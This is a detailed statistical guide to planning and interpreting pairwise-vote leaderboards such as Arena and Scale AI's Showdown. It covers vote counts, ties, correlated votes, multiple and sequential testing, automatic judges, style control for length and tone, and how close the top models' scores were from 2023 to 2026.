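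Lee suggests estimating the gap from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and using that estimate in the formula. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a full study of about 731 votes at 90% power. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%. If the true share were 70%, 66 votes would be enough, but if it were 50%, no number of votes would separate the models. A pilot that small can reveal a huge gap, but it is too small to estimate how many votes are needed to separate two close models. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as which model to release.

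The votes Lee analyzed came from an earlier period of Arena and mostly involved easy comparisons. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, the median winner took 82% of those votes, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect that lead. Only six pairs were 60:40 or closer, and three of them would have needed more than 500 votes.

### Allowing for ties and rejected votes

The formula gives n, the number of decisive votes needed, so the total number of votes is n divided by one minus the tie rate. At a 30% tie rate, 9,500 decisive votes require about 13,500 votes in total. "Both are bad" votes raise the total in the same way. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), a study of how to choose which models to compare, started from 135,609 Arena votes and removed 21,528 ties and 15,749 "both bad" votes, which left 98,332 decisive votes (72.5%).

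Quality checks further reduce the number of usable votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small voting site that ran for four days at a conference and online. Its organizers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed the checks, and 1,003 of those were decisive. At that rate, a team that needs 380 decisive votes would need to collect about 640.

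The last column of the table assumes that the gap is measured on decisive votes. If ties count as half-wins, as on most leaderboards, the same gap in points takes fewer votes to detect. At a 30% tie rate, a 10-point half-win lead corresponds to a lead of about 14 points among decisive votes, which takes about 4,600 decisive votes to detect, or 6,600 votes including ties. Ties raise the total if the target is a gap in decisive votes, and lower it if the target is a gap in half-win scores. A plan that doesn't specify which gap it targets could get the number of votes wrong by a factor of two.

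### The interval around a leaderboard score

Near an even split, each percentage point of win share is worth about 6.95 points of score. Multiplying 1.96 standard errors of the win share by that rate gives a 95% interval of

± 681/√votes

This is the interval for a gap between two models after that many decisive votes. It also approximates the interval for one model's leaderboard score, if its opponents have similar strength and well-established scores. We can check this against Arena's tables for 12 to 18 October 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) printed with each model's vote count and interval.

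| Board | Votes | Rule | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 911 | ±22.6 | ±20 |
| Code | 2,424 | ±13.8 | ±12 |
| Text | 4,892 | ±9.7 | ±9 |
| Text | 13,063 | ±6.0 | ±6 |
| Text | 31,437 | ±3.8 | ±5 |
| Text | 65,192 | ±2.7 | ±4 |
| Text | 79,415 | ±2.4 | ±3 |
| Video | 56,318 | ±2.9 | ±8 |

With few votes, the published intervals are slightly narrower than those calculated from the rule, probably because ties count as half-wins. At a 30% tie rate, counting ties this way would shrink the interval by 16%.

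With many votes, the published intervals are wider than the rule gives. This is probably partly because the opponents' scores are uncertain too, and collecting more votes on one model does little to reduce that uncertainty. Uneven matches also widen the intervals, by about 17% if every opponent is 200 points away. On the text and code boards, the rule is good enough for planning up to about 15,000 votes, but beyond that it overestimates the precision. On the video board it can be wrong by a factor of almost three, so the published interval is better whenever there is one.

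The interval for the difference between two models is wider than either model's own interval. If one score has a margin of 9 points and the other 8, the margin for the difference is roughly √(9² + 8²), or 12 points.

Separating two models through shared opponents also takes more votes than comparing them directly, because a vote against a third model gives information about only one of the two. To match the precision of 9,500 direct votes, each model needs about 19,000 votes against others, or 38,000 in total. On a leaderboard, those votes also help to rank the opponents, but a team that wants to compare only two models would spend less on direct votes.

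### Several votes from one person, or on one prompt

The formula treats every vote as independent. A person who likes short answers will tend to favor the same model every time, so twenty votes from that person contain less information than twenty votes from twenty people. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between two votes by the same person. If each person casts m votes, the required number of votes rises by a factor of

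1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.02, as it would be if people's long-run rates of choosing model A had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. With 20 votes per person, the factor is 1.38, so the number of votes needed for a 10-point gap rises from 9,500 to 13,100. If 100 raters cast 95 votes each, the 9,500 votes carry only as much information as about 3,300 independent ones.

Extra votes from the same people can't make up the difference. Lee's formula for votes from a single cluster implies that one rater's votes are never worth more than 1/ρ independent votes, which is 50 in this example. Detecting a 10-point gap therefore takes at least 190 raters, however many votes each one casts.

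On public sites most people vote only a few times. Scale AI allows one account per person on Showdown and found that about 60% of participants had judged three or fewer pairs. Users with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of all comparisons. Outside analysts can't always count votes per person on Arena, because the vote data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters. Lee tested for correlation between Arena votes on the same prompt and found almost none. But prompts on Arena rarely repeat, so the test could detect little, and it did not check for correlation between votes by the same person.

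Repeated prompts matter much more in a private comparison. When raters must pick a winner and the models are close, the correlation between two people's votes on the same pair of answers equals kappa. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs, kappa is 0.40. The 10,000 votes from collecting five on each of 2,000 pairs are then worth about 3,800 independent votes.

The cautious option is to count people instead of votes. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, did this for 34 participants who each made several choices between two answers. It calculated that 32 people would be enough to detect a 74% preference. The participants chose the personalized answer 62% of the time, and the formula above gives 136 people for a preference of that size, so the study presents the 62% as descriptive. Counting each person as one vote wastes information if that person's votes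 are only weakly correlated. Resampling whole people, with all of their votes, gives an interval that accounts for any correlation.

When ties, repeat voters and several models matter at once, simulation is easier than algebra. The analyst assumes a strength for each model, generates artificial votes, scores them, and counts how often the study gives the right answer. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used this method for 24 systems, with 30 comparisons per participant. Under conservative assumptions, the smallest simulated study that recovered the ranking at least 90% of the time had 80 participants. The real study had 106 participants, who made 3,180 valid judgments. This averages fewer than 12 judgments per pair of systems, far too few to separate two close systems from their direct comparisons alone.

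### Testing many pairs at once

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting a 10-point gap then takes about 20,300 decisive votes per pair instead of 9,500.

The correction for multiple comparisons can be smaller if only one model's rank matters. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes a confidence set for one model's rank from confidence sets that must cover all models' ranks at once. A set for one model involves only its nine comparisons with the others, so a 10-point gap takes about 15,800 votes per pair. A developer who cares about only one model should therefore choose it before collecting votes.

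An analyst can use the corrected tests to give each model a range of possible ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) sets a model's best possible rank at one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst at the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. The paper suggests Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on. Holm's correction finds every significant difference that Bonferroni's finds, and sometimes more.

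The resulting ranges can be very wide. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, the top model could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29 (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

As a shortcut, Scale AI ignores differences between models whose 95% intervals overlap. For two intervals of equal width, this amounts to a test at about the 0.6% level. This is too strict for a single pair, but too lenient for all 78 pairs among the 13 models on its first leaderboard, where the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.06%.

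### Stopping when the result looks good

A team that checks the votes every day and stops at the first significant result will report false differences much more than 5% of the time. With five evenly spaced checks, two equal models will look significantly different at some point in about 14% of studies, and with ten checks in about 19%. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. Their simulation used scores on a shared set of test questions instead of votes, but repeated checking causes the same problem with votes. Correcting for the number of models doesn't solve it, as *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) notes about earlier ranking methods.

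The easiest solution is to fix the number of votes in advance and test once. A team that wants to be able to stop early can schedule a few checks and set a stricter threshold for each. Under Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule, a team that schedules five checks can stop at the first one with a p-value below about 0.016, but the maximum number of votes rises by about 23%. For a 10-point gap, this means up to 11,700 decisive votes, though the study will often stop sooner if the gap is real.

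Other methods allow any number of checks at any time. Khosravi and Huo explain theirs with an imaginary gambler, and the idea is easy to apply to votes. Suppose one unit of money is split between two gamblers. One always bets a fixed fraction of her money on model A winning the next decisive vote, and the other does the same for model B. If the models are equal, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gamblers' combined money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The team can therefore check the total after every vote and announce a difference as soon as it reaches 20.

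This flexibility means that more votes are needed for the same chance of detecting a lead. If A leads by 50 points and the gamblers bet the best fraction for that gap, about 14%, the money reaches 20 units after about 360 votes on average. But an 80% chance of reaching 20 units takes about 500 votes, compared with 380 for a single test. The best fraction is also unknown in advance, so Khosravi and Huo average over five fractions from 3% to 50%.

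Khosravi and Huo's own method doesn't cover pairwise votes, but *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* presents one that does. It remains valid when the voting site uses earlier results to choose the next pair. According to Khosravi and Huo, it tests every pair of models in both directions and divides the 5% false-positive rate among all the tests. With ten models there are 90 tests, so the betting capital for each has to grow 1,800-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes two and a half times as many votes on average.

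### Choosing which pairs get the votes

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues designed a sampling rule for Arena that chooses each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the interval around its win rate. For a pair a with n votes so far and estimated variance Σ,

P(a) ∝ √(Σ/n) − √(Σ/(n + 1))

If their variances are equal, a pair with 100 votes is about 30 times as likely to get the next vote as a pair with 1,000. The variance is highest for evenly matched models, so these pairs also get slightly more votes.

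To test the adaptive rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and simulated new votes from those scores. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a set precision took 4,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 6,800 with random sampling, or 54% more. Estimating the scores took 16,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 17,200 with random sampling, only 5% more. The saving is probably smaller for scores because a model's score combines votes against every opponent, so a shortage of votes for one pair matters less. The scores were estimated to a precision of 0.3 on the base-e scale, or about 52 points, so the simulation doesn't show how much the rule saves when the gaps are 5 or 10 points.

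Arena's choice of pairs also serves other purposes. In its response to critics, Arena said that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Arena also tests unreleased models for their developers. Its policy, as updated in April 2026, requires at least one publicly available model in every battle, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. Scale AI uses Chiang and colleagues' formula on Showdown, but one of the two models must be the one the user is already talking to, so the mix of pairs differs from what the formula would produce.

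Uneven sampling can change the ranking. Suppose opponents P and Q are equally strong. Model X beats P 60% of the time and Q 50% of the time, while model Y beats each of them 55% of the time. If X mostly meets P, its estimated lead over the two opponents is about 70 points, and X ranks above Y. If X mostly meets Q, its lead is close to zero, and Y ranks above X. More votes don't fix this, because a single score per model can't reflect X's different results against P and Q. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, lists unbiased sampling of pairs among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model.

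The standard correction is to weight each vote by one over the probability of choosing its pair, so that every pair counts equally. Chiang and colleagues did this, and Sargent and colleagues show that it keeps the target ranking fixed when the sampling rule changes. The weighting also widens the intervals, because a few votes on a rare pair get large weights.

Lee studied which prompts to collect votes on. If one model's advantage is spread evenly over all types of prompt, no allocation of votes is much better than following the natural mix of prompts. If the advantage is concentrated in a few types, a small first round can identify them and a second round can focus on them. The second round then measures the win rate only on those prompts, and users with other requests may see no difference between the models.

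### Using an automatic judge to save votes

Sargent and colleagues combine human votes with predictions from a language model acting as a judge. For a single win rate, the method works roughly as follows. The judge predicts the winner on many prompts that no person has rated, and the average prediction gives a first estimate. People and the judge then both rate a smaller sample, and the average difference between the human votes and the judge's predictions is used to correct the estimate. A weight for each pair of models reduces the judge's influence if its predictions are poor.

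The number of votes a judge saves depends on how well it predicts an individual person's vote. With unlimited unrated prompts and the best weight on the judge's verdicts, the fraction of votes saved is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdict and the person's vote. A judge that matches a person's forced choice 70% of the time has a correlation of about 0.40 and saves 16% of the votes. Disagreement between people also limits the saving. If two people agree 70% of the time, even a judge that predicted the exact split of opinion on every pair would save at most 40%.

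In simulations with artificial data, Sargent and colleagues cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. The saving is in money, not human votes, because a more precise estimate lets a site run fewer comparisons on expensive models. They also prove that if people's votes are partly unpredictable, human votes on a pair can't shrink to a negligible share without a loss of precision.

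### Showing that two models are equally good

As Lee stresses, a test may find no difference only because it had too few votes. To support a claim of equality, the team must first choose a margin, the largest gap it would consider unimportant, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside that margin. The interval is conventionally 90%, because this is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for too large a lead and one for too large a deficit.

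Suppose a team decides in advance that a half-win gap under 20 points, where neither model scores above 52.9%, is unimportant. It collects 4,000 independent votes, of which model A wins 1,420, model B wins 1,380 and 1,200 are ties.

1. A's score is (1,420 + 600)/4,000, or 50.5%, a lead of about 3.5 points.
2. The standard error of the score is √(0.25 × 0.70/4,000), or 0.66 percentage points, where 0.70 is the share of decisive votes.
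3. The 90% interval is 1.645 standard errors either way, or ±7.6 points.
4. The gap is therefore between −4.1 and +11.0 points, well inside the margin of 20.

For these raters and prompts, the team can say that the two models are equal to within 20 points, but not to within 10. If it had collected only 200 votes with the same proportions, the interval would have run from about −30 to +37 points, which is too wide to show either a difference or equality to within 20 points.

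Showing that two models are equal within a given margin takes about as many votes as detecting a difference the size of that margin. If the models are exactly equal and all votes are decisive, an 80% chance of showing this takes about 2,600 votes for a margin of 20 points and 10,300 for a margin of 10. If one model really leads by 5 points, the 20-point margin takes about 3,300. The team must set the margin before seeing any votes, since otherwise it could always pick one just wide enough to contain the confidence interval.

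## Correcting votes for length and style

Suppose voters like longer answers enough to give them a 30-point advantage. If model A is 300 points stronger than model B, A stays far ahead whichever writes more. If A is only 10 points stronger and B writes the longer answers, B leads by 20. Style can therefore reverse the order of two models only when the difference in substance is smaller than the advantage from style.

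Voters may also rely more on style when neither answer contains an obvious mistake. The pseudonymous blogger ascl1u compared two ways of predicting who wins an Arena vote, from the models' identities and from the style of their answers. Between closely matched models, identity scored 0.53 and style 0.585, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect prediction. Word count had much less weight in those votes than in others (0.14 against 0.58), while paragraph structure and bullet points had more. The analysis is unreviewed, and identity's low score is nearly inevitable because closely matched models win about equally often. Style's score suggests that formatting sways some close votes, but it is also too low to explain most of them.

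### Adding style to the scoring model

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from August 2024, introduced Arena's method of style control. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, only a difference in strength between the two models can explain a win. Style control lets four features of the answers explain it too: the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The method has five steps:

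1. Count the four features in both answers of every vote.
2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count).
3. Rescale each of the four differences, so that their effects are comparable.
4. Fit one equation to all the votes at once:

   ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

5. Convert the β values to points and rank the models by them.

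Each β is a model's strength, and each γ is a style coefficient, which measures how much voters reward a feature such as length. The controlled score estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Dividing by the sum in step 2 makes the length difference relative. The formula gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. When neither answer has any headers, the formula divides zero by zero, so the analyst has to set the header difference to zero.

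The equation can separate length from strength because a model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next. Suppose models A and B receive 1,000 decisive votes, one per prompt. On 800 prompts, A writes the longer answer, always by the same ratio, and wins 56% of the votes. On the other 200, B writes the longer answer by that ratio, and A wins 44%. A has 536 wins in total, a lead of 25 Elo points. But each model wins 56% of the time when its answer is longer, so the fitted strengths are equal and the whole lead is attributed to length.

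The correction also widens the 95% interval for A's lead, in this example from about ±22 points to ±27. Restoring the original precision would take over 50% more votes. If A's answer had always been longer by the same ratio, it would be impossible to separate the effect of A's strength from the effect of answer length using these votes alone. A leaderboard can still separate them because it estimates the length coefficient from hundreds of other pairs. This assumes that voters reward length equally in all pairs.

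### What 200 extra tokens are worth

In August 2024, LMSYS fitted the model three times, once with length alone, once with formatting alone and once with both. Chen, Chiang and colleagues fitted it again with tone and emojis added in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025).

| Feature | Length only, 2024 | Formatting only, 2024 | Both, 2024 | With tone and emojis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
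| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |

Length matters far more than formatting. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three-quarters when the fit includes length, which means that most of voters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Adding formatting to the fit hardly changes the length coefficient, which was also nearly the same in 2024 and 2025. LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable in its votes from April to July 2025.

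Multiplying a coefficient by the feature and then by 173.7 converts it to points. An answer of 600 tokens against one of 400 has a relative difference of 0.2, so its extra length adds 0.2381 × 0.2 × 173.7, or about 8 points. That is more than the gap between any two adjacent models from third to seventh place on Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard in September 2025.

The figure of 8 points comes from applying the coefficient directly to the relative difference. LMSYS's formula also includes the rescaling in step 3, which the post calls "normalize" but doesn't define. Normalizing usually means dividing by the standard deviation. The relative difference lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. Eight points is therefore the minimum if LMSYS rescaled this way. If the standard deviation was 0.3, for example, the extra 200 tokens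 are worth 28 points.

| Answer lengths in tokens | Relative difference | Points without rescaling | Points if the standard deviation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 |
| 600 and 400 | 0.20 | 8 | 28 |
| 800 and 400 | 0.33 | 14 | 46 |
| 1,500 and 500 | 0.50 | 21 | 69 |

Anyone who publishes style coefficients should say how they scaled the features, since a reader can't otherwise convert them to points.

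### Which models moved in August 2024

LMSYS began with users' questions about why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. Models whose intervals overlapped could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts: before and after both |
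|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, stayed sixth overall and gained one place on hard prompts, so the published ranks don't support the post's claim that it rose substantially.

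Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while controlling for length moved it up only two, although length has by far the larger coefficient. A model's change in rank depends on both the coefficient and how much its style differs from its opponents'. A model that writes answers of average length gains little from a length correction, even if voters strongly prefer longer answers.

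### Tone and emojis

By early 2025, new models on Arena seemed more emotional than older ones. For the sentiment study, Chen, Chiang and their team used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to rate the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's messages. They added tone and the number of emojis to the four existing features.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. But these raw rates also reflect which models wrote the replies and how long the replies were. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 98 points. In the fitted model, the coefficients are 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0258 for a neutral one, a difference of about 9 points. As with length, rescaling could make the true figure larger, but even a figure five times as large would be less than half of 98. Most of the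 raw advantage of very positive replies therefore probably came from other differences between the models.

Some of the effect of tone came from length and formatting. When Chen and colleagues fitted tone and emojis without those features, the difference between very positive and neutral tone was 0.088 instead of 0.054. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero in both fits (−0.004 and −0.005), so there was no sign that voters rewarded emojis after accounting for tone.

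Voters preferred very negative replies to negative ones 65% of the time and to neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers suggest that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where a polite reply doesn't do what the user asked.

Controlling for tone, emojis, length and formatting together moved Claude 3.7 up and moved xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick down. According to Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to optimize for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, changed its policies and arranged to rank the public version separately.

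A developer can also influence style without training a new model. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (as updated in April 2026), lets a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A developer could use it to ask for longer or warmer answers.

### Length, formatting and waiting time on Showdown

Results from Showdown give an idea of how large the raw effect of length can be. In September 2025, Scale AI reported that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the side of the screen made no difference, the other 13% of votes were ties, and counting ties as half-wins gives the longer answer a lead of about 177 points.

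The raw figure probably overstates the effect of length itself, because the models that wrote the most were also strong. With Arena's April 2025 coefficient, a 2,500-token answer would gain between 28 and 92 points over a 500-token one, depending on which of the two ways of scaling above is used. The sites have different voters, so this is only a rough check.

Showdown's correction differs from Arena's in two ways. It uses the raw difference in token count, so a difference between 400 and 600 tokens counts the same as one between 4,000 and 4,200. It also includes the difference in loading time, because users watch both answers appear. Scale AI published separate rankings for each control.

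| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 Chat without any controls, and their intervals didn't overlap, but with all three controls GPT-5 Chat led by 53 points on Showdown's scale. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site, and the length control alone moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth.

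The formatting control mostly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. These models often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, and Scale AI showed it unchanged rather than asking them for formatted answers. The control estimates how they would have done with as much formatting as their opponents, which is useful to a company that can add the formatting itself.

The loading-time result is harder to interpret. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. However, the slower models include "thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering and did better than the ordinary versions on hard prompts. If some slow answers won because they were better, controlling for loading time removes part of the thinking models' real advantage. When only loading time is controlled for, the thinking version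 of Claude Opus 4.1 falls from second to seventh.

### Arena's default ranking and its newer corrections

Arena shows style-controlled scores by default on its text leaderboard. In August 2025, it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard, which ranks models that search the web. Arena had noticed that style affected these votes differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it used the plain model while it studied the difference.

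Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but its code, image and video rankings in only one version. Anyone who claims that a model is first on Arena should therefore specify the version, and anyone comparing scores from two dates should check that both come from the same version.

The same equation can correct for things other than style. Since May 2026, Arena has used it on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards to remove two biases in votes from converted direct chats, which favour the answer on the left and the developer of the earlier answers. The fit has an extra feature for each bias, whose coefficient absorbs the advantage that would otherwise affect the models' scores.

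LMArena's data from 2025 had already shown signs of the developer bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse after the first vote in a conversation, but the drop was smaller when the preceding answer came from another Gemini model. The same check on OpenAI's models gave mixed results.

The corrections for position and developer are better justified than the one for length. Arena picks both models at random, so a strong model should be as likely to appear on the left as a weak one, and the position coefficient measures little besides position. The developer coefficient may include some personal taste, since a visitor who chose to chat with a Gemini model may like how Gemini models write. This hardly matters for the ranking, because the effect would give an unfair advantage to developers whose models are popular in direct chat whether or not it comes from taste.

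### What the correction can get wrong

LMSYS and the sentiment study both warn that their analyses are observational. Nobody assigned the lengths at random, so the length coefficient also picks up the effects of anything correlated with length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Voters reward the better answer, but the fit attributes part of the win to length, which makes the controlled score too low for a model that shows its working.

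Sharing one coefficient across all prompts causes another problem, because people who ask for a one-line translation don't value length the same way as people who ask for a proof. The shared coefficient averages these preferences, so it corrects too much on some prompts and too little on others. LMArena calculated separate style coefficients for different kinds of prompts, and Arena's exception for search shows that the differences can be large enough to matter. Someone with enough votes can fit a separate coefficient for each type of prompt.

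Even a perfect correction may not suit every purpose. Users who like long, well-organized answers have a real preference, so a company that wants to know which of two models its customers will choose, as the models stand, should use the uncorrected votes. The corrected score is more useful to a company that plans to set the length and format itself, a researcher who wants to know which model is more capable, or a developer who is about to train on the votes and doesn't want the next model to pad its answers.

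Controlling for style can widen the gap between two models as well as narrow it. Suppose A leads B by 20 points. If A's style gave it a 15-point advantage, its lead after style control is 5 points. If B's style gave B a 15-point advantage, A's lead after style control is 35 points. Because the raw and controlled scores can rank the models differently, a team should decide which one to use for the comparison before it sees the votes, so that it isn't tempted to choose the one that favors its own model. It should then publish both.

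### Changing the style and keeping the model

The best evidence on style comes from changing it on purpose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this by telling several models either to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. The test, AlpacaEval, uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as an automatic judge to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model.

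The baseline was also a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Against its own ordinary answers, the model won 22.9% of comparisons when told in one added sentence to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The length correction narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. The concise version's remaining deficit could be leftover bias, or its shorter answers may have left out something useful.

Their correction is similar to Arena's, with three differences. It uses the absolute difference in length and flattens the effect when that difference is very large, it gives each model its own length coefficient, and it accounts for some prompts being harder than others. To get a corrected win rate, the analyst sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all the prompts.

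Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Arena did not control for style in early 2024, so its scores included any human preference for length. If removing the length bias of AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, brought its results closer to those scores, the judge was probably more biased toward long answers than people were. Teams should therefore not correct human votes with a length effect estimated from an automatic judge.

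A separate coefficient for each model also gives developers a way to cheat. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's answers and about as long. The uncorrected test gave these answers a win rate of 3.7%. A simple length correction raised it to 25.9%, because it attributed the losses to the short answers and predicted wins at equal length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient lowered the win rate to 12.2%. Arena's single coefficient for all models is harder to exploit, because no single model has much influence on it. But the same error could still help a model that often gives brief refusals, since the fit would attribute part of each loss to length.

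Dubois and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, called length-balanced. It calculates the win rate separately for prompts where the model wrote more and prompts where it wrote less, and averages the two. In the example of 1,000 votes above, the two rates are 56% and 44%, so the corrected win rate is 50%, the same as with the full equation. The method needs enough votes in both groups and was the easiest to cheat, but it is a good first check for a team comparing two models without a statistician.

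An automatic judge can't show how people respond, and Arena's coefficients for length and tone come from answers in which nobody varied either on purpose. In 2024 LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting, but the 2025 sentiment study was still observational. A private team can run its own small trial. Formatting is the easiest place to start, because software can remove headers, bold and bullets without changing the words.

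1. Collect answers from both models to the same prompts.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin to decide which answer keeps its formatting, and convert the other to plain text.
3. Collect votes as usual.
4. Compare model A's win rate when its answer had the formatting with its win rate when B's did. Half the difference is the effect of formatting.

Averaging the two win rates balances formatting between the models, so the team gets the comparison it wanted from the same votes. Detecting a 10-point effect of formatting takes about 9,500 decisive votes, as many as detecting a 10-point gap between two models. It is better not to show raters the same answer in two formats, because they would have only the formatting to vote on, and the result would exaggerate how much it matters in ordinary comparisons.

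Length is harder to randomize, because cutting an answer also removes content. A practical alternative is to randomize the instruction, asking each model to be brief on some prompts and detailed on others, and then measure how the instruction changes that model's win rate. This doesn't isolate length from content, but a company that deploys the model controls the instruction, so this is usually the effect it needs to know. A trial needs about 1,200 decisive votes to detect a length effect of 28 points, and about 14,000 to detect one of 8 points.

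## How close the top scores on the Arena leaderboard are, 2023 to 2026

A style effect of 8 to 28 points would have mattered little between the leading models of 2023, but by mid-October 2026 it could reorder most of the top ten. Tables published by IT之家 that month listed the first model on Arena's text board at 1525 points and the tenth at 1494. With that 31-point lead, the first model should beat the tenth about 54% of the time.

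### From first place to tenth

| Date | Points between first and tenth | Expected win rate of the first |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 311 (first to last of nine models) | 86% |
| Late 2023 | about 130 | 68% |
| Early 2025 | about 70 | 60% |
| Early 2026 | under 46 | under 57% |
| Mid-October 2026 | 31 | 54% |

The figures for late 2023 and early 2025 are converted from percentages in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual review from Stanford University's AI institute. The report gives the gap as 11.9% of the lower model's score in 2023 and 5.4% by early 2025. These percentages have no useful meaning because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. LMSYS had the leader, GPT-4-Turbo, at 1217 in December 2023, so 11.9% is about 130 points. The leader in early 2025 was at about 1385, so 5.4% is about 70 points.

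Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the top 15 text models spanned about 46 points in early 2026, so the top ten spanned no more than that. By October, the top 30 spanned only 49 points.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Arena added to the text board on 30 September, accounted for more than half of October's 31-point gap between first and tenth place. It led the second model by 18 points, while second and tenth were 13 apart. Without Argon, the gap between first and tenth would have been between 13 and 19 points. A single release can therefore roughly double the gap, so two dates are not enough to establish a trend.

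The gap between first and second place is even less stable. A 2024 table in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* lists Claude 3 Opus at 1253 points and two versions of GPT-4 Turbo at 1251 and 1248. The lead was 2 points then, about 10 in early 2025 and 18 in October 2026.

### The best model of each developer

Three companies can hold all ten top places, so it also helps to compare each developer's best model. In 2023 OpenAI's best model scored 1322 and Google's scored 1117 on the scale that Stanford HAI uses in its 2026 edition. At those scores, OpenAI's model would be expected to beat Google's about 76% of the time.

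| Date | First | Second | Third | Fourth | First to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google 1385 | OpenAI 1366 | DeepSeek 1362 | xAI 1288 | 97 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic 1503 | xAI 1495 | Google 1494 | OpenAI 1481 | 22 |
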